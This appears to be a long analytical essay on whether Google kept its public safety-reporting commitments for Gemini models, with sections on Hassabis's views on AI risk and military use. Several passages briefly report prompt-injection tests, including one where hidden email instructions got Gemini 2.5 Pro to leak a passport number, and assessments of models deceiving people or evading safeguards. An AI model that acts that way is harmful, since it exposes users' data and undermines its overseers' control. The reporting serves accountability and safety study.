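The exemption doesn't fit this case well. It applies only where the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, and Google later disclosed most of the disputed information. It published the results of its hacking exercises in April and named three of its outside testers in August. It is hard to see why those facts would have been too sensitive to publish in March. Google also didn't invoke the exemption in the statements quoted by Fortune and TIME.

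A better defence is that commitment VII concerns a company's practices as a whole. Google had published and updated its Frontier Safety Framework and had described its review process, including the role of the Responsibility and Safety Council. On this reading, Google had given the public the account of its practices that it owed, and a late card for one model would be a minor lapse in an otherwise compliant record.

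That reading is plausible, but even a general account has to be true, and one of Google's statements was not yet true of its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its filing of 22 April, Google wrote that details and results of its safety evaluations and red teaming "can be found in technical reports and model cards". The only card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at that point was the sparse one of 16 April, which had no red-teaming results. Another question on the form was how the company's reports reflect significant new releases, and Google answered by describing its annual progress reports.

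### Commitment VIII and the missing government

The letter relies mainly on commitment VIII. PauseAI's strongest charge is that Google "explicitly" violated this commitment by not stating whether governments took part in safety testing, even after reporters asked.

Because commitment VIII includes the phrase "if at all," a company can deny every government access to its models and still honor the commitment, as long as it says so publicly. The wording seems to rule out only silence. Google gave no clear public answer on this for Gemini 2.5 Pro until it replied to TIME in August, 157 days after the release.

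Google's best defence is that the commitment covers how it assesses risks in general. The wording refers to the companies' "AI models and systems", in the plural, and does not require them to report model by model, name testers or answer journalists. Google had also given a general explanation in the April filing, where it wrote that outside groups design their own tests and that the results go to the internal team and to governance bodies. Some groups work full time on the testing, others one or two days a week. For Gemini 1.5, the groups had included "a government body", so Google had given an account of how a government takes part, though a guarded one.

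So "explicitly" is too strong. The plural wording fits Google's reading slightly better, and on that reading the company did just about enough.

But the explanation oddly leaves out the model in question. Someone who read the filing in April could easily have assumed that a government body had routinely examined Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release, but the British institute had not. Fortune had also asked about the American institute, which belongs to Google's home government, but Google's August answer, as TIME reported it, covered only the British one. If the commitment applies to each major model, Google broke it for five months and has only partly made up for that since.

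### An argument among people who worry about AI

The letter also divided AI safety researchers on the web forum LessWrong. One was uncomfortable with it and thought it overstated the case. This critic noted that neither the Seoul nor the White House text set deadlines, and said Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing test results.

The critic's more interesting objection was to the focus on public releases. On this view, most of the danger comes from internal deployment, when a company uses a powerful model for its own work, and the launch date is a poor time to demand information. A strict launch-day deadline could also lead staff to rush their tests and neglect more important safety work. The critic would have preferred a deadline about a month after release.

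Others replied that the letter understated the problem. TIME had just reported that the British institute did not get the model before release. These researchers considered that worse than a late document, because the institute exists largely to examine models before the public can use them. One thought that probably no other outside group had tested the model beforehand either. That is a guess, but it is consistent with Google's technical report, in which the outside testing focused on the May version.

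Another reply, on deadlines, was that a company promising to report a model's capabilities knows people will expect the report at release. If the company wants two months, the argument goes, it can say so. It shouldn't let people believe the stronger promise and then defend itself with the weaker one. This seems right as a judgment of conduct, but it is less useful for deciding whether Google broke the words it agreed to, because those words don't promise a report at release.

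The critic eventually accepted that, on balance, Google DeepMind had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, but doubted that these particular commitments mattered much. By then the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. The letter's defenders also cared less about the few weeks' delay itself than about the unfinished testing they thought it indicated. Nothing Google has published shows whether they were right.

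The British government, which had co-hosted the summit, declined to say whether Google had kept its commitments. In July 2025, the technology secretary was asked in a written question to assess Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, replied in *Google* (Clark, 2025) that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that it welcomed a recent Google framework on deception in AI models.

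### Verdicts

In the table, a breach is a failure to do what the words require. A shortfall is a failure to serve the promise's purpose.

| Promise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House, reports on releases | Probable breach | The pledge covers every significant public release, and Google's report was late and incomplete |
| Hiroshima code, transparency reports | Shortfall | The code is a recommendation, so a company can disregard it but not strictly break it |
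| Bletchley, testing by governments | Shortfall | The British institute got the model after release, but no company had made a specific promise |
| Seoul, general pledge to report | Shortfall | Google reported the model's limits weeks late, against no stated deadline |
| Seoul, commitment I | Breach unproven; shortfall on outside testing | Google has not dated its dangerous-capability tests, and outside results count only "as appropriate" |
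| Seoul, commitment VII | Shortfall | Google described its system in public but not, at first, how it had applied the system to this model |
| Seoul, commitment VIII | Possible breach | The answer depends on whether the commitment applies to each model |

The verdict on the White House pledge is the most severe because Google has the fewest defences there. The pledge applies to each release, so a general description of Google's methods does not satisfy it, and the experimental label is irrelevant. Google's only real defence is that the pledge sets no deadline, and the requirements for a report's contents weaken that defence. A report should include the results of adversarial testing, and the April card had none. The June technical report had some, but for a later version of the model than the one the public received in March. Google could still point out that the pledge uses the word "should",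 so the breach is probable and not certain.

On the exact wording, the case against Google is therefore stronger under the White House pledge than under the Seoul commitments, which the parliamentarians cited in their letter. Their choice is understandable, since Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and the White House pledge was a promise to another country's government.

Google could end most of this argument by giving a date for publishing model cards. In its update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes expert reviews that take place before it launches a model or product, but the next sentence, about publishing model cards, contains no date.

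## Was Gemini 2.5 Pro an exception?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was not an exception in the spring of 2025. Google had handled at least one other model worse: it offered Gemini 2.0 Flash as a finished product with no model card. Google has since become faster at publishing cards for its most capable models. When it opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone in October 2026, the card was out by the end of that day. It is harder to tell how Google has handled its cheaper models and the three that followed Argon in November.

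Part of the difficulty is that Google's index of model cards mostly shows only when Google DeepMind last updated each card. The cards for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 have no date. A second column with the date of first publication would let anyone check how promptly Google publishes its cards.

The dates in the index still show the latest possible date of first publication, because a card must have first appeared on or before the day Google last updated it. Some cards also give the month of publication. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) is dated July 2026, and the index gives 21 July, so the card first came out between 1 and 21 July.

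The table uses these limits where no exact date is available. "Unknown" means the date is unverified and does not imply that Google concealed it. "Framework report" means a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Model | First public access | First model card | Documentation lag | Framework report | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unknown (announced February 2024) | Unknown | Unknown | None listed | No, only "a government body" |
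| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unknown (generally available by early April 2025) | First half of April 2025 | Unknown | None listed | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Unknown (experimental only) | None listed | No card | None listed | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | None listed | Three, in August 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unknown | By 26 September 2025 | Unknown | None listed | Unknown |
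| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Unknown | By 1 August 2025 | Unknown | None listed | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1–18 November 2025 | 17 days at most | November 2025 | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Unknown | By 17 December 2025 | Unknown | None listed | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unknown | 1–19 February 2026 | Unknown | None listed by mid-April 2026 | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Unknown | By 19 May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
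| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Unknown | 1–21 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unknown | 1–13 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown | By 2 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | None | October 2026 | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
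| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The backlog of spring 2025

In early April 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally available, but Google had still not published a model card for it. This undermines Google's explanation for the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Tulsee Doshi had said that an experimental model gets its card at its production launch, a rule Google had not followed for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card therefore looks less like a deliberate policy on experiments and more like a general habit of delaying documentation.

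The case attracted less attention because Gemini 2.0 Flash was not Google's best model. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they may not have required Google to publish a report on it. For customers, though, this was arguably the worse lapse, because Google was offering the model for use in finished products without a model card describing its limits.

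Google then caught up quickly. Its index lists a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite dated 10 April and one for Gemini 2.0 Flash dated 15 April, and the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April. The Flash-Lite card may be older than its date, since Google could have revised it, but three cards in a week still suggest that Google was clearing a backlog.

Other companies' safety documentation also had gaps that month. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety experts criticized it too. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

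The later members of the Gemini 2.5 family are harder to judge. Google's index lists Gemini 2.5 Flash together with an image model under one date, 26 September 2025, which doesn't show when the first card for the text model appeared. The technical report for the family came out in June.

Deep Think is the more encouraging case, because Google had held it back in May 2025 for safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* includes scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and gives its results as of July, so Google was still working on the card that month. The index lists the card's date as 1 August.

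### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published both a card and a framework report that month. The card was out by 18 November. The lag would be 17 days only if Google released the model on 1 November, and it was probably much shorter.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it was including more essential information than in earlier cards. It mentioned the training data, distribution and intended uses, all of which matter mainly to developers. The larger improvement for safety was the separate report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers four areas of severe risk:

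- information that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- machine learning research, where the worry is that a model could speed up the development of AI itself

Google DeepMind added what it called an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had contained no results in any of these areas. Within weeks of Gemini 3 Pro's release, the public could learn that it had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

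The next flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got less safety documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. The card came out in February 2026, no later than the 19th. Google DeepMind says readers can find the full results of its evaluations on its frontier safety page. But after the company added version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April, at least eight weeks after the card came out, the page still listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro.

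Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which leads to closer testing under the framework, so outsiders would want the details for a somewhat stronger successor like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google could reasonably reply that 3.1 Pro was an iteration of 3 Pro, and that its cards summarize the framework results anyway. A company doesn't need to write a long report for every small revision. But a summary gives only Google's conclusions, and outsiders need the full report to check whether they follow.

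For most of the following months, Google released only smaller, cheaper models under the Flash name. The cards for four of them are dated between May and September 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), that model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A chain like this can weaken safety testing if a company relies too much on previous results. Each model may be only slightly more capable than the one before, and so seem safe to release based on earlier tests. The last model may then be considerably more capable than the one staff tested thoroughly. Nothing suggests that this happened with the Flash models, but to rule it out, a reader would need to know when Google last ran the full set of tests, which a card's publication month doesn't show.

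The index partly addresses Kevin Bankston's worry that Google would stop publishing separate results for models it had adapted to special uses. Of the 28 entries under the Gemini heading, 16 are dated 2026. The index now includes separate cards for a model that operates computers, for several audio and image models, and for robots, though these cards do not necessarily contain the separate safety results that Bankston wanted.

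### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and said it would roll out soon. At first, Google gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

The card was in the index by the end of that day. Google also posted an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after the announcement. The full safety report is dated October, with no day, so it may have come out with the model or up to 18 days later.

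The card's lag is zero, counted from first public access. Only a few invited security teams outside Google had the model earlier, by 13 days. Google's "experimental" label had suggested a small trial of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but that model was open to everyone. Google had said that paying subscribers would get Argon first, and if some of them got it before 13 October, the lag would be a few days.

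Google was also more open about the role of governments. On the day of the first announcement, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had taken 157 days to give a clear answer about government testing. The US government also had the best claim to see the model, because it is Google's home government under the Seoul text. However, taking part in the process does not mean the model passed a test, and Google did not say in the announcement what officials had looked for or found.

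The Google DeepMind safety report runs to more than 90 pages, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation each contain about a page on independent outside testing, and another page covers outside testing in general. The assessment of whether Argon had reached the thresholds for loss of control has no such section. Loss of control means that people could no longer reliably direct or stop the model. Outsiders may have contributed to this assessment in some other way, but a company's own judgment is hardest to check in this area, and a second opinion would have helped most here.

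The Argon report covers loss of control at far greater length than the Gemini 3 Pro report did a year earlier, when Google called its work on misalignment exploratory. The chapter begins on page 63 and continues past page 90. It examines, among other subjects, whether the model is taking over AI research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of that research, but found that some components are being automated, with humans still involved. This is more candid than reporting a simple pass, because Google concedes that the model has started to do what the threshold is meant to catch.

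Google also tested its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. It checked how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Manipulation has a long threshold assessment but no matching safeguard tests. This suggests that Google thought Argon's abilities could do the most damage in cyberattacks and weapons. The tests don't prove that the model had reached a critical capability level in either area, since a careful company would test its safeguards before that point.

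Measuring from the launch date also leaves out internal use. Doshi told Mills that Google employees had been using Argon "in recent weeks", many of them for their hardest coding and research problems. For anyone who worries most about internal deployment, as the LessWrong critic of the PauseAI letter did, a lag of zero understates the delay, because employees used Argon for weeks with no public safety document. But neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House pledge requires a public report at that earlier stage.

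### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Two weeks after opening Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as the company's strongest model, with particular skill in cybersecurity. Google again gave selected defenders access first, through the Fairwind Program. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company wanted to gather feedback and improve its guardrails before a wider release. Google released the model more widely on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026), after a restricted stage of 13 days, as long as Argon's.

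On the day it announced Carbon, Google published the model's scores on two security benchmarks with the guardrails switched off. They were 54.8% on ExploitGym and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. Testing without guardrails shows what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

Google also reported that hidden instructions never hijacked Carbon on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. In the 2025 technical report, the most effective emails with hidden instructions had extracted a passport number from Gemini 2.5 Pro in up to 64% of attempts. The tests are different, so the two figures don't measure the improvement. But Google published the Carbon result before the public had access to the model, while it published the Gemini 2.5 Pro result almost three months after public access began.

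Still, these numbers come from a launch post, which is selective. Franzen noted that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. Model cards are meant to record such limitations. Google's index had no card for Carbon on 5 November, eight days after the announcement. Only invited defenders could use the model then, so Google was not yet late as measured by public access. It is unknown whether the card was ready five days later, when everyone got the model.

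TrustList also reported that Carbon was in the US government's voluntary testing process. So Google disclosed government involvement before general access for both of its strongest Gemini 4 models.

Two more models followed within eight days. Google announced Hydrogen, a cheap and fast model, on 12 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and developers could build with it from that day, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). Google announced Neon, which sits between Hydrogen and Carbon, on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

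Google handled Neon differently from Argon and Carbon. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the ordinary version was going straight to paying developers and subscribers, while a security variant was to go to Fairwind's defenders first. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk if the ordinary version lacks the variant's dangerous skills, but a reader would need the safety documents for both versions to know whether it does.

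### What Google has promised about publication

This would be easier to assess if Google had committed to a timetable. Google DeepMind has published four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks after the second version, so it had a current policy on severe risks.

The framework is mainly about what Google does internally. Version 3.0 describes four core components of such a policy. A developer should identify dangerous levels of capability, detect when a model reaches them, prepare plans to reduce the risk, and involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". Telling the public is not one of the four. Version 3.1 has a section on disclosures, but it shares a single page with sections on updates and past changes.

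Google has made more specific statements about publication elsewhere, and has changed them with little notice. In the card of 16 April 2025, it promised to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", in addition to a technical report for each model family. By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of regular reports from the card's introduction but kept the promise of technical reports. The introduction to the Gemini 3 Pro card in November contained neither promise, only a statement that Google might update the card from time to time.

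Google then did better than its shrinking promises. After dropping the line about regular reports, it published two long ones, for Gemini 3 Pro and for Argon. But Google can easily abandon a practice it hasn't promised to continue. On the frontier safety page, Google tells readers where to find the full results but gives no date for publishing them, so when the page had no report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody could point to a deadline that Google had missed.

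### How outsiders have scored the documents

A safety document can be published on time and still lack detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, assesses the contents of such documents in its AI Safety Index. For one indicator, it takes a leading model from each company and records which dangerous capabilities the company tested, how much detail it published, whether it compared the model with humans or other AI systems, and whether it related the results to its own safety framework.

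The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate" for detail. Google gave numerical results with comparisons and related them to its framework. Anthropic got "high" for Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published nothing on the subject.

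This seems about right. By July, Google had filled the gaps of April by publishing its technical report and the revised cards, but the institute still judged documentation that was less detailed than Anthropic's. The institute's summary of Anthropic's work also mentions Deloitte, a consulting firm that took part in the testing. Google had not yet named any outside testers.

The indicator measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its model is. A company that tests little and reports all of it could look better than one that tests a lot and keeps the results private. The indicator also doesn't account for lateness, so Google was not marked down for publishing the material months after the release.

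In the November edition, the Future of Life Institute examined eight companies. It used newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI but still used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google, so the edition does not cover Gemini 3 Pro. One new detail is that the institute credited Anthropic with running its final tests on the same version of the model that it released, which is a useful standard for Google too. The outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had mostly worked on the May preview, and none tested the final version. However, Anthropic did not test for chemical risks.

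### Is there a trend?

How long the public waited for results on dangerous capabilities is a better measure than the date of the first card, because a company can publish a card of only a few pages. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and published such results in June, about four months later. It had published none for the Gemini 2.0 generation by April 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it published them 34 days after the public first had access to the model. For Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, the results came out in the same month as the model.

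That is a real improvement, and it came with longer reports and an earlier statement about government testing. But it covers only a few flagship models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception. If Google published no full report between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, the gap was eleven months, slightly longer than the ten months Thomas Woodside complained about in 2025. This time, Google at least published summaries in its cards.

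Argon was also fairly easy to document on time. Almost a year had passed since the previous generation, and Google had 13 days between the first announcement and the general release. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon opened to the public within nine days of one another, which left much less time to document them carefully. Carbon matters most, because Google considers it stronger than Argon. If its card and safety report were public on 10 November, Google has kept up the improvement under pressure. If they came weeks later, Google has repeated what it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time with a model it advertises for its cybersecurity skill.

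## What does Hassabis believe about AI risk, and has Hassabis acted on it?

Hassabis has warned publicly about AI for more than a decade, and his warnings have grown more urgent as he has come to expect AGI sooner. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said everyone should think "very seriously" about safety and ethics. They expected human-level AI to take a generation of researchers, and saw the wait as an advantage because it would leave time for the safety questions. That November, Hassabis told an audience at the British Museum that human-level AI was "many decades away", but he wanted the debate to start at once (Bell, 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*).

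In an interview for TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, a few weeks before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. Within months he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", because OpenAI and Microsoft were directly challenging Google's business. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the remark.

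In May 2023, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention testing, publishing or slowing down, so signing it required little of a company.

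By 2025, Hassabis was talking mostly about the AI race. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that competition makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules have to be international to work. In Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he worried that criminals or hostile states would misuse powerful systems and that people would fail to keep control of the systems themselves. He declined to say how likely loss of control was, because very capable researchers disagree about it, and he took that to mean nobody knows enough to put a number on it. He thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

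TIME published that interview on 27 April 2025, eleven days after Google published a thin first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one day before Google replaced that card. The published conversation covers privacy, jobs and asteroid mining, but not the card. In June, Hassabis told WIRED (2025) that it could be "very bad" if the first AI systems had the wrong values or if their makers built them unsafely.

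Hassabis once believed that a single laboratory could handle safety on its own all the way to AGI, but now thinks only governments can solve the problem, according to the notes to an interview with Mallaby on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. In April 2026, he told Fortune (2026) of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race. But he said Google was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leading companies and the Chinese laboratories.

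A month later, after two hours of announcements about search boxes, video tools and smart glasses, Hassabis closed Google's annual product show by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of the era of AGI. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the team had argued over whether to include the line, and that he wanted to be honest about what he was thinking.

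### The plan for a testing body

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable AI models. He based the idea on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not its developer gave it away. At first, developers would volunteer their models for examination up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Over time it would write its own secret tests,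 so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories on the AI watchdog he proposed, and hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed with him.

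The timing may also reflect self-interest. In June, the US government had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic needed two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Any AI company would prefer known rules to that. Google had also fallen behind. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in the months up to August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). A slowdown does the least harm to the company that is furthest behind. But Hassabis was already asking for international standards in April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had just topped the rankings, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

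In August, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind, telling staff he wanted time to focus on the big picture. The next month, the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) names its three directors as Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In their launch essay, they list cyberattacks and biological threats as present concerns, and the loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. Legg told the Financial Times that a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering".

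The DeepMind Institute gives Hassabis a place to publish but, according to its own description, no say over any model. Its website carries a disclaimer that its essays, which include the July proposal, should not be read as Google's official view. So Google does not necessarily agree with Hassabis that a model should have to pass an outside test before release.

On 14 October, the day after Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone, Hassabis spoke at a summit in Dublin about the year's hacks by AI agents. He called them "early warning shots" and said bigger hacks could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought today's systems were still too weak to cause major damage.

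### Four beliefs and a late model card

It is easy to call Hassabis "risk-concerned" and then to find the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro hypocritical. But the label covers at least four beliefs, and someone can hold any of them without the others:

- AGI is dangerous.
- Developers should have their models tested before release.
- They should publish the results promptly.
- A careful company should stay at the frontier.

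Hassabis plainly believes that AGI is dangerous, but that implies little about how he would treat a model card in March 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not AGI. If he thinks that even the systems of October 2026 can't do major damage, he could have been sincere about the danger of AGI and still regarded a 22-day wait for a document about a much weaker system as trivial.

Hassabis has set out his belief in testing before release in more detail than his other beliefs about AI risk, and Google's conduct in 2025 looks worse when judged against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several common benchmarks, so it would very likely have counted as Frontier-class under his proposal. Google would have had to hand it over by 23 February 2025 to give examiners the full 30 days, but the UK AI Security Institute received it only after the public did. Hassabis made his proposal sixteen months later, however, and may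 have learned in the meantime. Google has since moved in this direction by entering Argon and Carbon in the US government's voluntary testing process before their general release.

A company could do all of this and still publish its model card late. Hassabis's plan requires developers to show their models to the standards body, but the essay has nothing about the body telling the public what it finds.

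Hassabis has said very little about publishing safety documents promptly. He mentions model cards once in the July essay, in a list of good habits that the body would encourage among frontier laboratories, alongside internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. He writes of cards "with technical details" but gives no deadline for publishing them. Under the plan, developers would eventually have to pass the tests, but publishing the card would remain a recommendation. In the 2015 lecture he said that DeepMind published "almost everything", but he was answering a question about research code, and he added that the company might have to decide case by case in future.

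Hassabis also does not appear to have commented publicly on the parliamentarians' letter, although they addressed it to him by name. Google's spokespeople responded for the company.

A late model card directly conflicts only with a belief in prompt publication, and there is no good evidence that Hassabis held that belief. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore weaker than it looks. This doesn't excuse the delay, because Google had made promises about public reporting, and those promises bind the people who run the company whether or not they consider them important.

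Hassabis also believes that a careful company should stay at the frontier, which is a reason not to slow down. He has acted on this belief more than he has argued for it. He told Axios in February 2025 that people were going to build powerful AI agents anyway because they are useful, and he spent the three years after ChatGPT trying to make Gemini the best model in the world. When he talks about slowing down, he means that everyone should slow down together. The July essay gives no point at which Google should hold back alone.

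If influence over AGI depends on having a leading model, then every week of delay hurts safety as well as sales, and an early launch is worth a late safety document. This reasoning is reasonable up to a point, since a company that nobody needs to listen to can't do much to shape the rules. But a company could use it to excuse almost any lapse, because one that thinks of itself as careful will always see some benefit in being ahead.

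### Three promises about weapons

Military use is a better test of whether Hassabis's conduct matched his words, because he had a clear position on it from the start. The issue involves three separate promises. The table combines details from Perrigo's interview and from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* by Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026.

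| Promise | Who made it | What it ruled out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the sale, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Google now sells AI that includes DeepMind's work to armed forces |
| Pledge on autonomous weapons, 2018 | DeepMind, and also Hassabis, Legg and others personally | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Turner argues that the Pentagon agreement breaks it |
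| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Google | Weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms | Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025 |

Most of what is known about the condition of the sale comes from Hassabis. He told the British Museum audience in 2015 that DeepMind had "already ruled out" military and intelligence applications when it joined Google, and that Google's leaders had liked the idea of an ethics committee. When Perrigo described the condition to him as part of the contract, Hassabis didn't dispute the description.

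Google adopted its principles after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, and Google abandoned the project. The principles covered the whole company, but they were narrower than the condition of the sale because they allowed military work that didn't involve weapons or improper surveillance.

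On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the prohibitions. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

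Hassabis defended the decision in two interviews, published in mid-February and late April, giving much the same reasons in both. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could still assume that democratic values would win. He also argued that the technology had spread. Ten years earlier, a refusal by DeepMind might have kept advanced AI away from armies, but now anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best. He thought Google should therefore concentrate on things it was unusually good at, such as defending against cyberattacks and biological threats, and that it had a moral duty to help there.

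Hassabis also gave Perrigo a more commercial reason, that working with governments makes it easier to work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. Asked whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI, he said he didn't think so.

In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh hard cases.

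These are serious arguments, and plenty of people who worry about AI would accept them. Hassabis's other claim, that "Nothing's changed about our principles", is harder to defend. He told Perrigo that the basic test had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did include such a test, but they also included flat prohibitions, which Google had just removed. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, objects that weighing each case as it comes is not a principle at all, since a principle is meant to stop people from talking themselves into something later. That goes a little too far, because a demanding test can still rule things out. However, outsiders have no way to check whether Google weighed the benefits honestly, whereas they could check whether it was keeping to a prohibition on weapons.

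### The Pentagon agreement

At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, by then Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis told staff he was comfortable with this, according to TechSpot's summary of a Business Insider report. He again mentioned cybersecurity and biosecurity, and said it made sense to support democratically elected governments.

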